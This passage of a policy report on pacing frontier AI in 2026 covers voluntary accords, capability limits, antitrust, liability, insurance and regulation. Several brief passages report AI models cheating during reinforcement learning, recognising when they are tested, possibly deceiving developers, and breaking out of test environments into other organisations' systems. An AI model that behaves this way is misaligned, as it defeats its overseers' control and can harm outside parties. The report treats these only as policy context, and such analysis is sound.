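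In early September Pachocki wrote that he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in Sloan (2026), *Pacing consensus*. On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on the subject, which proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

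Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety research. He dismissed the pause proposals of 2023 because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In the month-of-delay test, he was arguing that q had been close to zero but no longer was. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon expressed support.

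On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use;
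- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

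Gan expected the Accord to slow nobody down because it sets no limit on speed. A company with excellent auditors can still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The Accord's third layer could be useful later, since an auditor who already works inside each company could also check whether that company was keeping to a limit.

### Proposals for a shared capability limit

In OpenAI's 30 November post *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what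 would happen to one that didn't.

They suggested using *perplexity* as the yardstick, as Pachocki had eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, after the first stage of training, about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

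Loss is an attractive measure for setting a limit because it is a single number that developers already track, and it improves fairly predictably, so a firm could anticipate when it would reach the limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

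His main objection was that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The Rupture Brief gives an example from his figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would not have distinguished the two models, although the 15.5-point difference between them is more than twice the gap in November between Anthropic's strongest internal model and its best public one.

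A limit might also make things worse, because firms that could no longer improve the first stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". His concern is reasonable, because researchers at both companies have found that models sometimes learn to cheat during reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also noted that the companies' figures aren't comparable, because each tests its models on its own private code to make sure they haven't seen the answers in training. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. This wouldn't solve the problem of reinforcement learning. A limit on that would need a direct test of what finished models can do, and models now often recognise when they are being tested.

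### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new products can do this just as an agreement to raise prices can, because customers lose the choice that competition would have given them. Companies can also profit from a delay for reasons unrelated to safety. If each company's new model would mainly take customers from the others, they could all save money by agreeing to keep selling their old models.

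Carmakers have faced antitrust action for agreeing to limit competition over new technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American manufacturers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over a similar agreement about diesel engines. Because the EU enforces its own competition law, an American waiver would not necessarily protect AGI developers everywhere.

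Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978, holding that companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers that defended an agreement to delay a launch on safety grounds would be making much the same argument, although they might reply that their agreement concerned a specific hazard.

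The law treats some kinds of cooperation much more kindly than others:

| What developers do | Effect on the rivalry loss | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly ask the government for a limit | None until the government acts | Very low |
| Share safety research and reports of accidents | Small | Usually low |
| Slow down separately, each hoping that others follow | Removes it if the others do follow | Low, unless a court infers an agreement |
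| Agree on launch dates or capability limits | Removes it among the members | High without a waiver |
| Obey a law that limits them all | Removes it among the firms covered | Very low |

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model belong in the third row because they adjust their pace to each other without making an agreement. Real executives might find that hard without talking to each other, and a court could treat public promises as evidence of an agreement.

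Chatbot subscribers made a similar argument in September 2026, when they sued several developers over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. Public support for the same policy is not by itself an agreement. The subscribers would also have to show that any agreement harmed them, which is difficult because developers spent the autumn releasing new models and cutting prices. But defending even a weak case takes time and money, and may make executives reluctant to discuss safety with each other.

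Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Altman is right about most safety work, such as sharing tests or warning a rival about a flaw. His claim is weaker if "safety work" includes a joint promise not to launch, which is the kind of agreement that would remove the rivalry loss.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Some antitrust experts who oppose a formal exemption would still welcome guidance from regulators on which talks between companies the government considers lawful. Guidance seems better than an exemption for common tests and accident reports, because it keeps the ban on ordinary collusion in place. It would give little protection to a pact on launch dates, since customers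 could still sue.

### Who benefits, and who is left outside

Critics also suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself.

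Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its form. A limit on speed preserves the existing order because everyone advances at the same rate, while a limit on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader gives up its lead altogether. By this reasoning, each company's preferred limit suits its own position. Amodei, whose company had the higher revenue, wanted speed limits, while OpenAI proposed a limit on capability in a month when its sales were flat. This is a good reason not to let them write the rules alone, though it doesn't prove that either is insincere. Newcomers could suffer under both kinds of limit if they had to pay for the same audits and evaluators as companies a hundred times their size.

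Chinese developers are a harder problem, because no American pact would bind them. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear handing China the lead. If the best Chinese models were six months behind the American ones, an American pact could last a few months and still leave its members with a smaller lead. A two-year pact would leave them like a firm that slows down alone, unless Chinese developers slowed too. They might slow a little, since they would have fewer new American models to distil.

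Amodei therefore wants coordination with China while the United States keeps its restrictions on chip exports, which help preserve the lead that pacing would use up. In his second essay, he welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government would learn about the other's accidents through the hotline, but not how fast the other's developers were advancing in secret, which it would need to know before it could safely hold back.

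## Liability for harm as a reason to wait

Even developers that agree to wait together can ignore the external harm, which is $4 trillion in the worked example. Liability law can make a firm take that harm into account, because injured people can sue for their losses.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under *negligence*, an injured person must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. American judges sometimes consider a firm careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. This resembles the month-of-delay test, except that it counts everyone's losses, not just the firm's. If a week of testing would have cost $10 million and prevented $50 million of expected harm, a firm that skipped it would have a poor defence.

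But the injured person has to identify the precaution that the firm failed to take. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of a longer article, the law professor Gabriel Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with AI. He adds that current American law doesn't count not building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution. Negligence law therefore gives a firm a reason to run sensible tests, but much less reason to withhold a system that nobody knows how to make safe.

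Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbour who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Because the firm pays even for accidents that no precaution would have prevented, it has to consider whether to deploy the system at all. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk even when everyone takes care. A judge could put training unpredictable AI systems in this category, but might hesitate to call a chatbot that people use every day uncommon.

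*Product liability* applies to things that firms sell. The injured person must show that the product was defective, for example because it lacked a safeguard. In principle, it doesn't matter how careful the maker was, but American courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was affordable, which is much like asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

A firm that uses an AGI only in-house isn't selling a product, so product liability may encourage it to keep a dangerous system away from customers without making the firm more careful with it. If the system escaped and hurt someone, the victim would probably have to rely on negligence or strict liability.

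### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to cover products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. The injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. But a judge can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

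The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Companies can't use it to claim for lost business. A maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could protect an AGI developer from the most important claims, since researchers still have no reliable way to find out whether a model has dangerous goals.

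In the United States, injury law comes mainly from the states. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The most important ruling came in May 2025, in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, who alleged that Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, holding that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects such as missing age checks rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties then settled, so no jury heard the case.

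Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Another lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a companion chatbot's operator harms them by breaking the state's safety rules. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two U.S. senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim for AI systems.

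### Liability in the month-of-delay test

In the worked example, full liability raises what the firm expects to save by waiting from $1 billion to $5 billion, but waiting costs $6 billion. The firm waits only if an agreement also removes the rivalry loss, lowering the cost of waiting to $4 billion.

A firm that pays for all the harm its product causes but receives only part of the benefit can wait too long to release it, because the firm doesn't count what customers would gain beyond the price they pay. In the 1980s, several American manufacturers stopped making a whooping-cough vaccine as lawsuits mounted, and in 1986 Congress set up a no-fault compensation scheme to keep the remaining ones in business. Liability might similarly lead a developer to withhold an AGI that could design new drugs.

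### Damages that a firm can't pay

The $5 billion figure holds only if the firm could pay for a $5 trillion disaster. But the disaster in the example costs the firm $1 trillion, perhaps everything it is worth, before anyone sues. Outsiders could win $4 trillion in court and collect almost nothing. The firm would then expect to save only $1 billion from a month's care, the same as with no liability. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986.

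Liability works better for smaller accidents. If an accident would cost outsiders $100 billion, a firm worth $1 trillion could pay in full, so it would value safety work as highly as the victims would. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. If it can afford only one safety project, it might choose the one that prevents the smaller disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of this problem, known as the judgment-proof effect, from studies of environmental damage.

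A firm's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because most of it is expected future profit, which an accident can wipe out. Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its bankruptcy auction in December 2026 brought bids of a little over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

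### Whether liability could stop a race

In Tan's model of two racing firms, the shared loss from a disaster cancels out of each firm's comparison. Damages don't, because they fall only on the firm that deploys. The smallest prize for which a firm would launch becomes

smallest prize = (launch cost + chance of failure × liability) ÷ chance of success

In the earlier example, where failure cost each firm $1 trillion, a firm without liability would launch for any prize above $125 billion. With liability of $2 trillion, the prize would have to exceed $3.125 trillion, or (50 + 0.6 × 2,000) ÷ 0.4 in billions of dollars. That is also the prize needed to justify a launch when both firms' losses count, which is why Tan concludes that liability must reach twice each firm's own loss. A smaller liability can still be enough in a particular case. For the example's $1 trillion prize, about $583 billion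 would stop the launch.

Tan's threshold counts only harm to the two firms, so the right figure for society would be higher. It is also far more than a developer could pay. Tan accepts this and recommends making firms put up as much money as they can.

Tan also argues that liability can deter a launch even if the launch might leave no courts to enforce it. The firm would pay a deposit into an account it didn't control, and would forfeit the deposit if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This part of the argument works because the firm would lose the money on launch day, when courts would still exist to enforce the forfeiture.

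But under Tan's formula, the firm pays only if the system fails. If failure means extinction, the owners lose everything anyway, so the threat of losing the deposit adds no deterrence. Charging the firm at launch avoids this problem and requires less money. In the example, a guaranteed loss of $350 billion would stop the launch, and a guaranteed loss of $1.2 trillion would deter as strongly as a $2 trillion loss imposed only after a failure.

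Such a deposit is closer to a licence than to liability for harm. A firm whose dangerous system passed the tests would get its money back, so the deposit's value as a deterrent depends on how well the certifier can test. Tan also argues that firms can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so their fear of paying for a survivable one protects against unsurvivable ones too. That is reasonable if the same fault would cause either, but not if a firm can cheaply prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger in place.

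### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil's main proposal also depends on a link between small accidents and large ones. Weil would have courts award *punitive damages*, which are money on top of compensation for the victim's loss, after a near miss. A near miss here is an accident that the firm can afford to pay for but that is related to a risk of catastrophe. The firm would in effect pay in advance for a disaster after which nobody could collect damages.

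Suppose that dangerous systems cause 200 near misses for every disaster that does $4 trillion of external harm. Punitive damages of $20 billion per near miss would total $4 trillion, and a firm worth $1 trillion could pay the damages for any one near miss. If a month of safety work reduced near misses and disasters by the same proportion, it would save the firm an expected $4 billion in damages on top of the $1 billion it already counted, for the total saving of $5 billion that ordinary lawsuits can't produce.

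If there were only two near misses for every disaster, however, each award would have to be $2 trillion, which the firm couldn't pay. Weil concedes that the framework "wouldn't work very well" if near misses are rare, or if the people running AI firms expect them to be.

Firms might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, a developer might stop its agents from breaking into websites in ways that outsiders notice, without making them any less willing to deceive the developer. To address this, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the near miss would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible in theory, but judges and juries would have to decide a question on which AI researchers may well disagree.

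American law is a long way from allowing this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the proposal might violate the right to due process, that accidents correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, and that the awards would give firms only a noisy signal. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's losses are likely to be constitutional. If a near miss cost its victims $100 million, a $20 billion award would be 200 times their losses.

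Weil thinks legislators are more likely than courts to make these changes. Legislators could also announce the rule before the first accident, whereas judges have to wait for a case. This matters if AI improves faster than lawsuits move through the courts.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should have a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. Weil is right about the problem, but liability is weakest where a catastrophe would come without near misses, and a check before deployment would be more useful in those cases.

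### Insurance

Compulsory insurance is another way to make a firm pay before an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that the law has to require it, because a firm has no reason to insure against damages it could never be made to pay. If the premium reflects the risk, the firm saves money by becoming safer. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous systems, so a firm couldn't deploy one until an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the firm could afford.

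The insurance industry is too small to cover the worst cases. The broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, at about $700 billion in 2024, less than a fifth of the external harm in the example. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) treats nuclear power as a successful precedent because the law assigns liability clearly, requires insurance and uses government support for what insurers can't cover. But the coverage required of American reactor operators, including a shared industry pool, totals only about $16 billion.

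*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI companies jointly own a not-for-profit insurer and pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Each company would then lose money when another had an accident, so it would have a reason to check its rivals' safety. The paper also notes an argument for limiting punitive damages, the reverse of Weil's approach. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave taxpayers covering the losses while firms keep the profits.

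Some insurers have been pulling back from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader one. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, so they may slow customers down more than developers. A developer without insurance has more of its own money at stake, but no insurer asking to see its safety tests. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because it couldn't get insurance.

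### What lawsuits have changed

Character.AI is the clearest case of a firm restricting an AI product while being sued over injuries. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Between the lawsuit and the announcement, the company had added warnings, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents, but had let the chats continue.

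The announcement also followed several other events. In September, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and other chatbot companies, parents testified in the Senate, and more families sued. California's governor signed the state's companion-chatbot law on 13 October. On 28 October, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its decision the next day.

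The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits. This omission is only weak evidence that the lawsuits mattered little, because a firm being sued has good reason not to link a safety change to the claims against it. Still, the timing suggests that publicity and the threat of new laws influenced when the company acted more than the lawsuits did. The lawsuits probably had an indirect effect too, since Garcia's case generated much of the publicity. The company also had fairly little to lose from the restriction, as it said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users.

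OpenAI faced similar claims but kept ChatGPT available to teenagers. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued. Others have sued since, including a Canadian mother, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six more states followed in October, Moen reports. Parents in North Carolina are also suing Google, after their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI, according to Love's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026).

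These cases have led firms to add safeguards, but no large developer is known to have withdrawn a general-purpose model because of them, perhaps because the damages would be small relative to developers' finances. If 1,000 families each won $10 million from OpenAI, the total would be $10 billion, which is about three months of the company's revenue and less than 1% of its valuation.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, partly blaming "potential litigation related liabilities" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). But computing alone cost it $56.1 million in the first eight months of the year, about $7 million a month, and its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. The company's filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics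 of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

Bankruptcy won't take the app off the market either, because the new owner will keep it running if the court approves the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. It had already settled with Garcia and several other families, so the sale doesn't show that they went unpaid. But if a developer went bankrupt after an accident, its AGI could be sold in the same way, and the buyer could keep earning money from it without paying the people it had already harmed.

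## Regulation that delays, limits or forbids deployment

Regulation can act before an accident, whereas liability makes a firm pay after one. It can require a developer to test a system before selling it or to seek permission, or it can forbid building the system. As of December 2026, the European Union can order a general-purpose AI model off its market, but no American law written for AI lets officials stop a developer from releasing an AGI. The laws in both places put even fewer limits on a system that a developer uses only in-house.

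### Learning about the danger before or after release

The usual argument for delaying a useful technology is that the government can learn more about it in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a faster-growing new one. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors already using it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger is real.

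In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a real danger takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is real falls to about 8% after 20 years without any sign of it and to 3% after 40. Society should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as the danger becomes less likely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

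A more capable technology should spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when its benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of their total value.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too early because they ignore part of the damage it does to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation that does serious harm to a democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, whereas a single tax rate can delay adoption but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

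The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken literally for AGI. The model only works if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4% in the example. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18% a year.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that society learns about harms at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and is more likely to show up when use is wider. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an AI system brings $1 trillion of benefit in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also does $3 trillion of damage in each.

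| Policy | Expected net benefit over both periods |
|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 |
| Use it everywhere, and withdraw it if harm appears | $600 billion |
| Use it everywhere, with no way to withdraw it | −$100 billion |
| Use it in half the economy, then everywhere unless harm appears, with no way to withdraw it | $100 billion |

On average the system does slightly more harm than good, so a government that could learn nothing more about it would forbid it. If the government can withdraw the system later, full use is the best policy, because what it learns is worth the risk of one bad period. If it can't withdraw the system, a partial rollout is better. Gans agrees that when laboratory tests can reveal the harm, there is no reason to release a system just to learn about it.

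A developer could withdraw an AGI that ran only on its own servers, but not one released as open weights, and perhaps not one that had escaped its control. Gans was writing mainly about misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which are harms that society usually has a chance to correct. His argument supports releasing a controllable system in stages, but it is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

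### Growth, extinction and deaths from delay

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction faster growth could justify. In the simplest version, society should keep using AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where *g* is the yearly growth AI brings, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States, where people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a 1% risk, the cost is 6% and society should go ahead. With a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and it should stop at once.

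Even at 1%, society should stop eventually, because people value their lives more as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal:

| How extra money loses its appeal | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration. The useful result is how sharply the answer changes with numbers that nobody knows.

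One important exception is AI that also cures diseases. Jones finds that large risks can then be worth taking, because people gain years of life as well as income, and the value of extra years declines more slowly than the value of extra income.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing, building it lengthens the average life unless the chance of extinction is above about 97%.

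That answers whether to build the system at all, not whether to wait a month. About 5 million people die each month, or 0.06% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a month's wait is worthwhile for people alive today if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The firm in the month-of-delay test would wait only for a cut of 0.6 points. Bostrom similarly concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

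The 1,400 years are a generous assumption, and an AGI that does office work as well as skilled people might be far from curing ageing. Counting future generations would also favour much more caution, since extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas a month's delay would prevent hardly any.

### What each legal tool does to the firm's decision

Different laws change different terms of the month-of-delay test: the lost profit M, the rivalry loss R, the danger q that waiting removes, or the firm's own loss L.

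| Legal tool | Main effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Raises L slightly, because customers and courts can see what the firm knew |
| Compulsory testing before release | Lowers R, because rivals must wait too; raises q if tests find faults that engineers can fix |
| Approval before release | Replaces the firm's test with an official's, who can count external harm |
| Fine for an unsafe release | Lowers M, because releasing earns less |
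| Fine after an accident | Raises L, up to what the firm can pay |
| Limit on development | Lowers R among the firms it covers; may raise M by making internal use less valuable |
| Ban | Removes M and R for firms that obey, provided their rivals obey too |

Approval requirements and bans are the only tools that don't depend on the firm's own calculation of gains and losses. A fine must be large enough to outweigh the gain from release. In the worked example, releasing the system leaves the firm $5 billion better off than waiting, so a fine must exceed $5 billion if regulators catch every offender, or $10 billion if they catch half.

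### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the Western laws. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual turnover matched its third-quarter rate of $68 billion, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A fine of that size would not change the decision in the worked example, but losing the European market might.

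The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but they can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work. It mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that some lawyers argued the research exemption meant the Act did not cover such tests.

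Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December. The investigations matter for AGI because the same exemption might cover much of a developer's early in-house use of a system it had not yet put on the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which few other laws require. But the state can't stop a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

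New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban before she signed the bill.

An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give federal officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September,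 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Axios reported that the framework referred to "state of the art" models without defining them, and that companies still didn't know how long reviews would take.

A voluntary review can still have some effect. OpenAI told the administration about its plan to delay Astra, although it was not required to. A 30-day review is about as long as the 27 days that passed before Astra's launch, and it may add no delay if officials test a model while engineers are still building its safeguards. The White House Accord later added a promise of audits, but no power to block anything.

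Since August 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment and register before offering influential chatbots to the public. The rules exempt companies that use generative AI only in-house.

| Law or policy | Can it stop a release? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, usually after the model is on the market | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only through reporting |
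| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Only through reporting |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No, it concerns models about to be released |
| China's 2023 rules | Yes, for services to the public | No |

A developer that fears regulation can therefore avoid most of it by keeping its AGI in-house. If the chips that would have served customers are worth as much when used for research, as in one of the earlier examples, the developer loses very little by doing so.

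### Proposals to block releases and training runs

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed rules modelled on aviation safety. An approved outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

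Amodei's November essay extended the plan to internal models. Developers would have to assess each frontier model when they started training it or using it in-house, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "something close to a license to train". Under the extended plan, a firm could no longer escape a ban on release by keeping the system for itself. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum, so that states could set stricter rules.

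The same essay proposed the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor. The wait would slow progress less than it might seem to, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slower progress would provide an extra year or two.

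Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait. Even with six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure, though Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. A law that also bound Anthropic's rivals would ease that pressure.

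A California bill introduced in early December, SB 27, would combine a waiting period with a cap on the share of compute that large developers spend on frontier research. Both would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the number of days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but point out a serious loophole. The bill exempts models trained with less than a certain amount of compute, and a new model below that threshold may already be better than the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. Independent checks on how developers divide their compute would begin only 18 months after the cap takes effect.

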